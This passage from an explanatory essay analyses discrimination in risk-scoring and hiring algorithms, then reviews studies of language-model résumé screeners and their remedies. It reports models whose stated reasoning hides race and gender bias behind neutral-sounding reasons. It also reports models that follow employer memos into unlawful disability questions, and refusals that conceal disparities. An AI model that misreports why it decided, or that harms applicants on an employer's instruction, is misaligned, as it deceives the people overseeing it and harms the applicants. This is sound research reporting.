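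There is more evidence that the vendor accepted some disparity. Brennan told ProPublica that it is hard to build a score without items that can correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, because leaving them out lowers accuracy. He chose to tolerate the correlation for the sake of prediction, though this doesn't suggest that he wanted Black defendants to get higher scores. The county's response to ProPublica is less informative, because an official's promise to look at the findings "up close" could reflect either concern or politeness.

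Using arrests as the target is a specification error if courts want to prevent crime. Unlike the car lender that used late payments as its label, courts have no better label in their files. A court that knows arrests are a poor measure may use them because it has nothing else, so keeping the target is weak evidence of indifference. But if a county mainly wants to keep its jail from filling up, rearrest is close to what it cares about, because an arrested person takes up a cell whether or not he is guilty. The same model would then be doing what the county wanted, and any objection would be to the goal.

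Some of the errors are failures of learning. *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (Montana, Nagin and colleagues, 2023) found that the relationship between risk factors and later arrest changes between generations. A model fitted to people born earlier can misjudge younger defendants of every race, so a county that wants accurate scores has to keep updating it.

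Better prediction could still help the groups that courts detain most. Kleinberg and colleagues report an estimate, from a study of pretrial release in New York, that an algorithm could in principle let judges jail 42 percent fewer people with no increase in crime. Most of those released would be Black or Hispanic, because nine in ten people in jail were. This supports the alignment view to the extent that courts detain people by mistake. Using the algorithm would not equalize the error rates, and the reduction in jailing depends on judges following its ranking.

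The clearest sign of a correctable fault in Broward was that COMPAS overstated women's risk relative to men's. ProPublica found that 47.5 percent of women with high scores were rearrested within two years, compared with 61.2 percent of men with high scores. COMPAS therefore failed on sex the same standard that Northpointe had used to defend it on race. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward did not use it. If the county knew about that test and wanted scores to mean the same thing for everyone, it had no obvious reason to reject it.

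## Hiring: age cutoffs, learned résumé scores and job-ad delivery

In Broward, the vendor and the county both contributed to the overstated scores for women. Companies often share responsibility for hiring software in the same way, because one builds the tool and another decides how to use it, which makes it harder to tell whose wishes the tool carried out. The tutoring company iTutorGroup is a simpler case because it allegedly put its own rule into its own software.

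### A rule that rejected people by age

iTutorGroup hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. In 2022 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, sued the company. According to the EEOC (2023), iTutorGroup had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and more than 200 qualified applicants lost their chance at a job because of it. The company settled for $365,000.

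According to the agency's complaint, as reported by HR Dive, one applicant gave her real birth date and was rejected immediately. About a day later she submitted the same information with a more recent birth date, and the company offered her an interview. Kleinberg and colleagues wanted investigators to run this kind of check on a stored model, but this rule was simple enough for someone outside the company to detect.

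The law firm Seyfarth points out that the complaint alleged only that the form asked for birth dates and that the software applied the two cutoffs. News reports nevertheless described the lawsuit as one about artificial intelligence. The rule was not learned from data, so there was no learning error. If the allegations are true, somebody had to choose the two ages and enter them, so the rule itself is a record of that choice.

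The gap between those ages makes an innocent explanation less likely. An employer using age as a crude stand-in for stamina or how long a tutor will stay would need some reason to think that women reach the limit five years before men. Under the alleged rule, a woman of 57 would be refused even if a man of the same age with the same résumé would not be.

The disclosure test yields little. iTutorGroup denied all the allegations, and the US District Court for the Eastern District of New York's *Consent Decree* (2023) contains no admission or findings of fact. The company also argued that its tutors were independent contractors, whom the federal law on age discrimination in employment does not protect. That argument concerns the outside standard, not what the software did. By the time of the settlement the company had stopped hiring American tutors, so it never had to choose between keeping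 the rule and giving it up. If it resumes hiring them, the decree bars it from asking for birth dates before making an offer and requires it to interview the people it allegedly turned away.

If the allegations are true, the software faithfully executed a harmful objective. The cutoffs would be a specification error only if, for example, a programmer had set them without the managers' knowledge.

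### Amazon's résumé scorer

Amazon's abandoned résumé screener had no written rule about women. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, relied on five people who knew the project. Starting in 2014, a team in Edinburgh that grew to about a dozen people built 500 models, each for a particular job type and location. Each model learned to recognize about 50,000 terms from past résumés, and the system gave candidates one to five stars.

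By 2015 Amazon had realized that the scores for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The system marked down résumés that included the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges. It favored verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which are more common on male engineers' résumés.

The usual explanation is that the models learned from ten years of résumés that came mostly from men. Goodman argues in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* that a tool looking for résumés like those in its training data is almost certain to reproduce the existing workforce. But whether a shortage of women in the training data is enough to produce the penalty depends on what the models predicted, which Dastin does not report.

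Suppose 900 men and 100 women applied to a company for engineering jobs, and the word "women's" appeared on 50 of the women's résumés and none of the men's.

| What the model predicts | What the old records show | Effect of the word on a score |
|---|---|---|
| Who got hired, at a company that hired 10% of the men and 10% of the women | 5 of the 50 got jobs (10%), the same rate as everyone else | None |
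| Who got hired, at a company that hired 10% of the men and 6% of the women | 3 of the 50 got jobs (6%), compared with 9.8% of everyone else | Lowers it |
| Who resembles past applicants | Only 5% of résumés contain the word | Lowers it |

In the last two rows, the model does what its designers specified, but the specification is a poor stand-in for the goal of finding good engineers. This is a specification error, much like Earnest's alleged copying of its underwriters' decisions.

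A learning error could produce the same penalty. Even if the company in the example gave every applicant a 10 percent chance, three or fewer of those 50 women would get jobs about one time in four. A model that gives too much weight to such a small sample will learn to penalize the word even though it had no bearing on who was hired. With 50,000 terms per model, Amazon's system had many opportunities for this kind of error. Dastin's sources also said it often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs and that its results were almost random, which suggests it learned badly in general.

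Amazon's engineers edited the programs to ignore the particular terms they had found. The sources said this did not guarantee that the programs wouldn't sort people in other discriminatory ways. For example, a model that ignores "women's" can still score résumés higher for containing "executed".

Amazon does fairly well on the disclosure test. It found the problem itself, tried to fix it, and disbanded the team by the start of 2017, well over a year before the Reuters report. However, Amazon lost little by giving up a tool that chose almost at random, so dropping it does not show that the company would have sacrificed a useful one. The earlier edits are better evidence that Amazon did not want the bias, because the engineers made them while they still hoped to use the system. Kasy could reply that the company was protecting itself from future lawsuits. No public document records a limit that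 Amazon set before the project began, so the records test gives no result.

It is also unclear whether any woman lost a job because of the scores. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates". Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the recommendations but did not rely only on them, and Amazon did not dispute that recruiters had looked at them.

The discrimination most likely came from a specification error combined with learning errors, although this diagnosis rests on anonymous accounts. If a memo showed that managers wanted more engineers like the ones they had, much of the behavior would count as faithful execution instead.

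### A science-careers ad that fewer women saw

Women can also miss out on a job because they never hear about it. In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) tested how an algorithm delivered an ad for careers in science, technology, engineering and math that they explicitly intended to be gender-neutral. They ran it on Facebook in 191 countries, according to Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*. Men saw the ad 20 percent more often than women.

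Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation is that advertisers value younger women more and so pay more to reach them. The Lazaridis Institute, a Canadian business research center, identifies women aged 25 to 34 as the group most in demand. An algorithm designed to get the most from an advertiser's budget will therefore show the ad to more men.

Advertisers compete in auctions for each chance to show someone an ad. Suppose the careers ad enters 100 auctions for men's attention and 100 for women's, with the same bid each time. Rivals outbid it in 28 of the men's auctions and 40 of the women's. The ad reaches 72 men and 60 women, or 20 percent more men than women, although the advertiser never specified sex.

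The advertiser pays nothing for the expensive auctions it loses, so the average price it pays may hardly differ between men and women. This could explain why, in the Facebook results, the cost of a click was around 12 cents for either sex, differing by only a tiny fraction of a cent, even though the difference in views was large.

Tucker also bought ads on other platforms, and Marginal Revolution's *They modeled this* (2021) quotes Scientific American's figures for them. On Google, $181 bought about 38,000 views by men and 29,000 by women, at 19 and 20 cents, which must be prices per click. On Instagram, it cost 95 cents to reach a man and $1.74 to reach a woman. On Twitter, $31 bought about 52,000 views by men and $46 bought 66,000 by women, or 60 and 70 cents per thousand views. Women were more expensive to advertise to on all three platforms, but they saw the ad less often than men on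 Google and more often on Twitter.

Price is not always the cause of a skew, either. In *STEM and teens*, Cecere, Jean and colleagues (2019) ran an ad for high school students on a social network that charged the same to reach girls as boys. The ad still received 24 fewer views from girls than from boys on average. The Intercept (2021) describes a later audit that found a gender skew in Facebook job ads. The auditors could not explain it because outsiders cannot inspect the delivery system. The system may have learned from who clicked on similar ads in the past, which Lambrecht and Tucker (2017) listed as a possible source of bias in an early presentation of their work.

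The records test is unusually easy to apply to the 2019 study because the researchers were the advertisers and stated their goal, which was to give men and women an equal chance of seeing the ad. The delivery system optimized for cost-effectiveness and had no term for gender balance. Everyone agrees about what the algorithm did, but it was a specification error for the advertiser and closer to faithful execution for the platform, which sells attention to the highest bidder.

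A field test cannot show how a real employer would react to learning of the skew. Matching the men's views would have taken another 9,000 views by women, which would have cost about $25 at Google's average price per view, and perhaps somewhat more in practice. An employer that knew this and declined to pay would be placing very little value on reaching women. An employer willing to pay might still hesitate, because buying women's views separately means choosing by sex who sees a job ad.

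Platforms have had more time to respond than the researchers' hypothetical employer. Facebook changed its ad delivery under a legal settlement, so the change is only weak evidence that it had considered the skew a defect. The evidence therefore best supports treating the skew as a specification error for the advertiser and a tolerated disparity for the platform. The diagnosis for the platform is less certain because price and past clicks could both have contributed.

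### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells recruiting software to thousands of employers. In February 2023 Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has disabilities, sued the company in a federal court in California. He alleges that employers using the software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, once at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. As of December 2026, no court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone. Courts have so far ruled on which claims may proceed and who may join the suit.

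Federal employment law mainly binds employers, and Workday was not Mobley's prospective employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that a vendor can still be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has delegated a traditional hiring function to it, such as rejecting candidates. According to Seyfarth's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), she distinguished Workday's software from spreadsheets and email programs because nobody delegates decisions to those. Mobley had alleged that the software took part in deciding and was not "simply implementing in a rote way" what employers asked for. Seyfarth notes that a rejection at 1:50 a.m. does not settle whether the software took part in the decision, because a basic minimum requirement set by the employer would work just as fast.

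Lin supported her reading with a hypothetical in which a vendor deliberately builds a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling the employers that use it. If vendors could never be agents, nobody would be liable for this intentional discrimination. She did not find that Workday had done anything similar. According to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024), she dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination and let the disparate impact claims continue. Applicants can still bring disparate impact claims despite the federal agencies' retreat.

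On May 16, 2025, Lin preliminarily certified a collective action on age, allowing applicants aged 40 and over to be notified of the suit and join it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine stresses that the bar at this stage is low. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), Workday objected that employers use its features differently and that a tool might even train itself on each employer's own workforce. Lin replied that a common system could still have an overall effect that statistics could prove. Workday's point still matters for a diagnosis, because the same code could favor different applicants at two firms if it learned from young staff at one and older staff at the other.

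The next major ruling, on June 22, 2026, concerned proxies for disability. Jill Hughes, another plaintiff, alleges that hiring tools can treat medical leave, or a work history that suggests treatment and recovery, as a sign of poor health. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* includes employment gaps among the alleged signs. Lin let the allegations stand because they fell within the permission she had already given Hughes to amend the complaint, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. She did not rule on whether they were true. She also held that under California law a vendor is directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers are liable.

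Workday responded with two filings on November 10, 2026, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). One opposes nationwide classes that could include millions of applicants. The other asks Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says two companies built the three disputed features, each customer turns them on and configures them, and no evidence shows that the software scored most of the people who joined. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

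Workday also says that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that had not. The comparison is sensible, but individual accounts are a weak way to make it. Suppose employers without the features advance 12 of every 100 younger applicants and 10 of every 100 older ones, while employers with the features advance 12 and 6. The age gap is three times as large in the second group, but an older applicant who sends 100 applications to each group would get 90 rejections from the first and 94 from the second, and would hardly notice the difference. Detecting such a gap requires rejection rates by age. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include it.

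### Whose intention counts?

Workday attributes the intention to the employer. In a 2025 brief, it gave the example of a customer that sets the software to reject anyone unwilling to relocate. In such a case, the software applies a rule the employer chose, as iTutorGroup's software allegedly did with age. But the disputed features also include one that compares a résumé with a job posting. Although the employer writes the posting, the method of comparison comes from whoever built the feature, and the employer may never see how it works.

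A rejection can depend on both the vendor's scoring and the employer's cutoff. Suppose a vendor's tool scores candidates from 0 to 100 and subtracts 8 points for a gap of more than six months in a work history. An employer sets the tool to reject anyone below 70. A candidate whose skills are worth 75 points took nine months off for cancer treatment, so she scores 67 and is rejected. She would have passed if the vendor had ignored gaps or the employer had set the cutoff at 65, though neither wrote a rule against people who have been ill.

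Suppose that each company would have changed its part if it had known that gaps often reflect illness, and that a company which did know left its part unchanged.

| Who knew | For the vendor | For the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Specification error | Specification error |
| Only the vendor | Accepted disparity | Specification error |
| Only the employer | Specification error | Accepted disparity |
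| Both | Accepted disparity | Accepted disparity |

Lin's hypothetical vendor is an extreme version of the second row, because it wanted the exclusion and hid it. Judging the tool only by what the employer, its operator, wanted leaves out the vendor's intent, even though the vendor may have written most of the specified objective. The records and disclosure tests therefore have to be applied to both companies, and to each choice separately: who made it, what they knew, and what they would have lost by changing it.

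Splitting the question this way lets each company blame the other. The employer can say it trusted the vendor's tests, and the vendor can say the employer set the cutoff. Looking at who could have noticed the disparity offers a partial answer. An employer that hires 20 people a year can learn little from its own figures, but a vendor serving thousands of employers could in principle detect a pattern across all of them. Workday told the court in 2025 that it has no access to its customers' applicant data. In 2026 it told ITPro that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they "do not harm protected groups". Both statements can be true if Workday tests on other data, but then the quality of that data matters a great deal.

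The evidence on Workday does not yet support any diagnosis. The company denies that its tools discriminate, so nobody can observe how it would respond to a disparity it had acknowledged. The most useful records would be the results of its tests by age, race and disability, and logs of which features each employer turned on and what the employer did with the scores. A court may never need to decide intent, because the claims that survived in 2024 are for disparate impact.

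## Language models as résumé screeners: what alignment training changed

Some newer hiring tools use a general-purpose language model to read résumés and recommend whom to interview. Developers first pre-train the model to predict the next word in a huge body of text, which produces a base model. They then adapt the base model to follow instructions and give answers that people approve of, a stage called alignment training or post-training. In the earlier cases, better alignment was a possible remedy for discrimination, but in language models, alignment training could also be a cause of it.

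### Ten models before and after

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, tested 29 language models on jobs in 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of US employment. They generated résumés with known amounts of education, experience and skill. A short block on each résumé gave the candidate's sex and race (Black or white) and said whether they reported a disability. Each model made 70,800 choices between two résumés and had to answer "1" or "2" each time.

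The researchers then estimated how much weight each trait carried, using the equation

log(chance of choosing *i* / chance of choosing *j*) = Σ weight × (*i*'s value − *j*'s value),

where the sum runs over every qualification and demographic trait. The 20 models with alignment training chose women 13 percent more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8 percent more often than white ones. They chose disabled candidates 6 percent less often than candidates without a disability. In a contest between two people, 13 percent more often means that the woman wins about 53 times in 100 and the man 47.

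Every one of the 20 models favored women, and all but two favored Black candidates. Some models favored disabled candidates, while others favored candidates without disabilities. Human employers, by contrast, give Black applicants 32 percent fewer positive responses and disabled applicants 41 percent fewer, according to a pooled analysis of field experiments that Wang and colleagues cite. Those experiments compared callback rates, whereas the models had to pick one of two people, so the results are only roughly comparable.

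The researchers compared ten finished models with their own base models to find out what alignment training contributed. The paper's title calls the result amplification. The weight on being female rose by 396 percent, the weight on being Black by 413 percent, and the penalty for disability by 152 percent.

### How much of the amplification is better reading

The weight on every qualification also rose, by 235 to 352 percent. The table shows the published weights as wins per 100 contests against an otherwise identical rival. The last two columns show each weight divided by the weight on a year of education.

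| Candidate's difference from the rival | Wins, base models | Wins, finished models | Worth in years of education, base | Worth in years of education, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman against a man | 50.6 | 53.2 | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| Black against white | 50.5 | 52.4 | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| Disabled against not disabled | 49.1 | 47.8 | −1.6 | −0.9 |
| One more year of education | 50.5 | 52.4 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
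| One more year of work experience | 52.3 | 59.9 | +4.4 | +4.1 |

The base models chose almost at random. If a screener applied the finished models' preferences in one contest out of five and flipped a coin in the other four, women would win 50.6% of the time, Black candidates 50.5%, and candidates with an extra year of education 50.5%, the same rates as with the base models. Most of the "amplification" for sex and race is therefore what we would expect if alignment training had only taught the models to do the task they were given.

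The same screener would choose disabled candidates 49.6 times in 100, but the base models chose them only 49.1 times. Relative to the weight on qualifications, the disability penalty shrank after alignment training. A disabled candidate needed about 1.6 extra years of education to match a rival under the base models, and 0.9 years after alignment training. The penalty also shrank relative to work experience, grades, technology skills and general skills. Judging by the study's standard errors, the small rises for women and Black candidates, measured in years of education, could easily be chance, but the fall for disability probably isn't.

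The headline is still correct for an applicant. A disabled person loses to otherwise identical applicants more often under a finished model than under a base model, and the greater weight the finished model gives to grades does not make up for that. But no sensible employer would screen with a base model that gives qualifications almost no weight. An employer who wants to know whether language models make hiring worse should compare finished models with the people they would replace.

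Wang and colleagues use "alignment" for all the training that separates a finished model from its base model, including training to follow instructions. The ten pairs of models are good evidence that this training as a whole changed the decisions, but they can't show how much of the change came from training aimed at fairness or safety.

### Who loses most, and a possible cause in the training data

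Among finished models, the disability penalty was larger for candidates without work experience. Disabled candidates with experience won about 7 percent less often than otherwise identical rivals, while those without it won 11 percent less often. The researchers compare this to a form of statistical discrimination in which human evaluators assume the worst about a group when information is missing. Disability was unrelated to skill in their résumés, so any such assumption was wrong, but a model could not have learned that from two résumés.

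The penalty also rose with an occupation's share of disabled workers, from about 4 percent where the share was smallest to about 9 percent where it was largest.

To explain why disability fared worse than sex or race, Wang and colleagues examined the training data of Olmo-3, the only model family in the study with fully public training data. They looked at 110,295 safety examples, about 5 percent of the sample conversations used in alignment training. Disability came up in 4.6 percent of these examples, race in 5.1 percent and gender in 5.8 percent. The gap was wider among examples that argue for a group's equal standing, where disability appeared 34 percent less often than gender and 40 percent less often than race.

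The researchers also measured how changing a label on a résumé shifted Olmo-3's internal state toward one answer or the other. By the model's last layer, alignment training had moved the effect of gender and race labels in the candidate's favor and the effect of disability labels slightly against the candidate.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. It comes from one model family and a small part of its data, and nobody retrained the model with more examples about disability to see whether the penalty fell. Much of the asymmetry also existed before the models saw any safety examples, which leaves less to explain. The gap between the treatment of women and disabled people was equivalent to 2.8 years of education in the base models and 2.2 in the finished ones.

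If the explanation is right, the model was trained on reasonable examples of arguments for treating women as equals, but wrongly learned from them to prefer the woman when it compares a male and a female engineer. The training should have taught it to ignore sex in that comparison.

### A racial gap that changed direction

Résumés rarely state a person's race, so a test that signals race through names is closer to real hiring. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 language models pairs of applications for real entry-level jobs. The applications in each pair differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans. The models answered "yes" or "no" on whether to offer each applicant a phone screen.

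The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favored white names. Out of 24,024 pairs, it advanced only the white-named applicant in 953 and only the Black-named applicant in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. A large field experiment with human employers had found a gap of 1.6 points. None of the 13 later models significantly favored white names. Seven favored Black names even after correcting for the number of models tested, with the largest gap, 3.01 points, in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-3.5-turbo also favored men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested on sex favored women.

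Gao and colleagues suggest that newer alignment methods first overcorrected a preference for white applicants learned in pre-training and then moved toward neutrality. They did not test this, and a single model from 2023 is a weak basis for a trend. GPT-3.5-turbo had also been through alignment training, so such training does not always push in one direction. The base models in the study by Wang and colleagues already slightly favored Black candidates, which fits poorly with the idea that models learn a preference for white candidates in pre-training. But the two tests signal race differently, and a model may respond differently to a name than to a label.

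A finished model can also have no preference. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex. Llama-3.3-70B showed no racial gap, although the smaller Llama model had the largest one in the study.

### What the developer asked for

A developer's written rules are the best available record of what it wanted. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, includes a section titled "Uphold fairness". It says that a model helping people make decisions should not "discriminate or show preference based on demographic details or protected traits" unless the law or the context requires it, as with a minimum age for a service. OpenAI gives this rule its highest level of authority, so neither an employer nor a software company building on the model can override it.

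In the document's example, which is close to résumé screening, a user asks for a score on a proof by a student named Mike, then on the same proof by a student named Maria. Giving Mike 5 and Maria 4.5 violates the rule, and by the same reasoning, so would giving Maria the higher score. A screener that prefers women or Black candidates therefore breaks the rule, just as one that penalizes disability does.

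OpenAI acknowledges that its released models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. It revised the document in August 2026, and the summary of changes in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) does not mention the fairness rule.

For OpenAI's models, then, these preferences look like an alignment failure relative to the developer's stated goal. If the people or programs that graded answers rewarded favoritism, OpenAI specified the wrong objective. If they graded even-handedly and the model learned a preference from training meant to teach respect, the failure was in learning. Outsiders would need the grading records to tell which happened.

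A rule is easy to write, though, and Earnest allegedly failed to enforce its own. Delaying a model's release because of these gaps would be better evidence of what a developer wanted. GPT-5.4-mini showed no gap, as one would expect if its developer had enforced its rule, but this could have other causes.

The rule also applies only to OpenAI. Most of the models in both studies come from other developers, and OpenAI's rule is no evidence of what Meta or Alibaba wanted.

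The employer is a separate party with its own goal. An employer that asks for the better of two candidates has not asked the model to give women an advantage worth about a year of education. That advantage makes the employer lose some good hires and exposes it to legal risk, because US employment law also protects men and white applicants from disparate treatment. Unless the employer wanted that preference, the model has failed to follow the employer's instructions.

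### Instructions that work only in simple tests

The obvious remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested four such instructions, from a short reminder about the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. The instructions kept racial and gender gaps close to zero in simple tests, where the model saw a résumé and little else.

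The gaps came back when the researchers added details that a real employer might include. With Meta's name, location and a description of its culture in the prompt, three leading commercial models favored Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points. The gap for one open model, Mistral Small 24B, grew from 2 points to 11. Asking the commercial models to reason before they answered removed the gap, but it returned when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Whenever a bias appeared, it favored Black or female candidates.

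Meta's description included lines about wanting people from all backgrounds, which might call for a preference. When the researchers deleted those lines, the gaps stayed about the same size, so the models were probably not responding to them.

The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched the stated reasoning for any mention of race or gender in conditions where the decisions were clearly biased, and found none. For Claude 4 Sonnet, they looked at 63 résumés where the decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and in each case the model gave neutral-sounding reasons for whichever answer it reached. An employer that keeps these explanations as a record of why it rejected people would have an inaccurate record that shows no sign of bias.

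### Editing what the model represents

Karvonen and Marks had more success with the model's internal state. As a language model reads a résumé, each of its layers turns every word into a long list of numbers, a vector **v**. The researchers fed the model text about white people and Black people, averaged the vectors for each group, and took the difference. After rescaling, this gives a direction **u** along which the model's state varies with race. The average of the two groups' positions on that direction is a neutral point *b*. While the model screens real résumés, the edit replaces each vector with

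**v**′ = **v** − (**v**·**u** − *b*)**u**.

Suppose text about white people averages 4 on this direction and text about Black people averages −2, so the neutral point is 1. Résumés at 3.5 and −2.5 both move to 1. Nothing perpendicular to that direction changes, so most of what the model represents about the candidate's skills stays intact. The researchers did the same for gender.

The edit cut the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually to below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership in an alumni group of a historically Black college, even though the researchers had found the direction using other text. On a standard test of general knowledge, the four edited models scored 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points lower than before.

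An employer that rents a model over the internet usually cannot edit its internal state, so the developer would have to do it. Karvonen and Marks tested only two races and two genders. They did not test disability, the trait for which Wang and colleagues found a penalty.

### When the employer's policy is the problem

None of this helps if an employer wants to discriminate. *HireWatch* (Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt, 2026) tested whether models obey employment law when the employer pushes them to break it. The study gave 18 models a bank of 200 interview questions. Fifty of these, such as "Do you have any disabilities?", were unlawful under federal law or official guidance, and nine lawyers checked the classification. Each model had to choose 25 questions for a job interview. If it chose at random, about 25 percent of its questions would be unlawful.

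Given only a job description, every model stayed below 7 percent. The researchers then added employer memos. One was a company policy with mandatory areas to assess, and another stated that the firm's insurer required candidates to have no pre-existing conditions.

| | Job duties only | With the company-policy memo |
|---|---|---|
| Human resources professionals | 1.2% unlawful | 11.6% unlawful |
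| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 63.4% |

Half of the models did worse than the professionals under the policy memo. A model's good behavior without pressure did not reliably predict how it behaved under pressure. Newer models often, but not always, did better. Under the insurance memo, the unlawful share fell from 41.7 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.4.

A model that follows the insurance memo does what its employer asked, much as iTutorGroup's software allegedly did when it applied the company's age rule. The model is aligned with the employer in the narrow sense, and training it to follow instructions more closely would make it discriminate more. OpenAI distinguishes "misaligned goals" from "harmful instructions" in its list of risks.

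A written reminder worked much better here than it did against hidden preferences. An instruction naming the relevant laws cut the unlawful share under the policy memo by a median of 10.6 percentage points. It cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's unlawful share from 36.9 percent to 1.2 percent, averaged over all four memos. Adding the text of the laws made almost no further difference, so the models probably already had the legal information and needed a reminder to put it ahead of the memo. The professionals' unlawful share also fell, to 1.9 percent.

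Telling a model to obey the law probably does more to prevent questions about disabilities than to reduce bias in résumé screening, because the model can recognize such a question as unlawful and leave it out. A slight preference between two résumés doesn't show in any single answer, and the model's stated reasoning never mentions it, so the model has little it can identify and correct. This remains a conjecture because the two studies used different tasks and mostly different models. The instruction also depends on the employer, and an employer that wrote the insurance memo is unlikely to add it.

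### Building fairness into the reward

Developers could instead change alignment training. In a common method, they ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Any prejudice in people's choices can pass through the reward model into the language model.

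Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, put a limit on the reward model. Let *q*ᵢ be the average probability it gives to the answer people preferred, in examples that involve group *i*. Training minimizes the usual prediction error, subject to

|*q*ᵢ − *q*ⱼ| ≤ τ for every pair of groups.

Suppose the reward model gives the preferred answer an average probability of 0.80 in examples about men and 0.70 in examples about women, and the limit on the gap, τ, is 0.05. The gap is twice the limit, so training adds a penalty that grows until the gap shrinks. Other versions of the limit compare groups only within the same age or education level, or treat correctly and incorrectly ranked answers separately.

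The researchers tested three small language models on questions that invite a stereotype but don't contain enough information to answer. The most effective version for each model lowered a standard bias score from 14.7 to 6.8 for Gemma-2-2B, from 11.9 to 9.0 for Phi-3-Mini, and from 11.4 to 8.0 for Qwen-2.5-1.5B, with little loss of accuracy. They did not test résumé screening.

It is uncertain how well this would carry over to hiring, because the limit requires the reward model to match people's choices equally well for each group but does not require those choices to be fair. If raters consistently preferred answers that turned down disabled candidates, a reward model could match their choices equally well across groups and stay within the limit.

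Choi and colleagues also prove a modest guarantee that a language model trained with the limited reward will be no less fair than one trained with the ordinary reward, apart from some error terms. One of those terms is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples from the smallest group, so halving it takes four times as many examples. The guarantee is weakest for groups that rarely appear in the data, which in Olmo-3's safety examples means disabled people.

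*Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (Hall, Subbiah and colleagues, 2025) leaves the language model unchanged and weights its reasoning instead. The model works through a case 32 times, and a separate reward model scores each line of reasoning for fairness. The final decision is a vote in which a line of reasoning with average score *r* gets a weight proportional to exp(*r*/0.2), so fairer reasoning counts for more. In one example about reoffending, reasoning that cited the defendant's race scored 0.70 and reasoning that didn't scored 0.93. If those were the only two votes, the second would carry 76 percent of the weight.

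In a task where the model predicted people's occupations from short biographies, this method cut the gaps between men and women by more than 20 percent. But it can only penalize prejudice that appears in the reasoning. Race and gender never appeared in the reasoning of the biased screeners that Karvonen and Marks studied, so all of that reasoning would probably have received high scores.

### What refusals can hide

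Alignment training also teaches models to decline some requests, which can make discrimination harder to measure. Suppose a model screens 100 disabled applicants and 100 others.

| | Disabled applicants | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Model declines to judge | 20 | 0 |
| Model judges | 80 | 100 |
| Model recommends an interview | 40 | 50 |
| Interview rate among those judged | 50% | 50% |
| Interview rate among all applicants | 40% | 50% |

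An auditor who excludes the model's refusals finds no difference between disabled applicants and others. But the model recommends 40 disabled applicants and 50 others, and the employer interviews only the people it recommends.

How researchers handle refusals could affect their results. Gao and colleagues exclude any reply that contains neither "yes" nor "no". Wang and colleagues exclude candidates without a high school diploma, because a model might take them for minors and decline to evaluate them. Nghiem and colleagues count a refusal as zero unlawful questions, which is sensible for a test of legal compliance but gives a perfect score to a model that declines everything. Excluding irregular replies can also change a result a great deal. Counting only replies that listed exactly 25 questions lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's average share of unlawful questions from 2.47 percent to 0.10 percent.

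A screener that rejects nearly everyone causes a similar problem. Karvonen and Marks had to replace Claude 4 Sonnet with an older model in their top-10-percent test because it rejected almost all the candidates, leaving too few acceptances to compare. Forcing a choice between two people, as Wang and colleagues did, avoids this problem and can expose a preference that would stay hidden if the model could reject both. Forced choices may also exaggerate how much the preference matters in practice, since an employer can usually interview both people.

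## Which alignment techniques would have prevented each case

Most of the systems in these cases were ordinary predictors or written rules, which developers can correct more directly than a language model. The available techniques address different problems, and nearly all of them require the operator to cooperate.

### Choosing a better target

The simplest remedy for a specification error is to predict something closer to what the operator wants. In the health program, predicting chronic conditions instead of costs nearly doubled the Black share of the top-ranked patients. This works only if the operator can say precisely what it wants and has records of it.

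Even a target that seems obvious needs a definition. Watson-Daniels and colleagues point out that a lender predicting default must first decide how many months of missed payments count as default. An employer hiring salespeople could predict each applicant's annual sales, how well they would work with colleagues, or whether customers would enjoy dealing with them.

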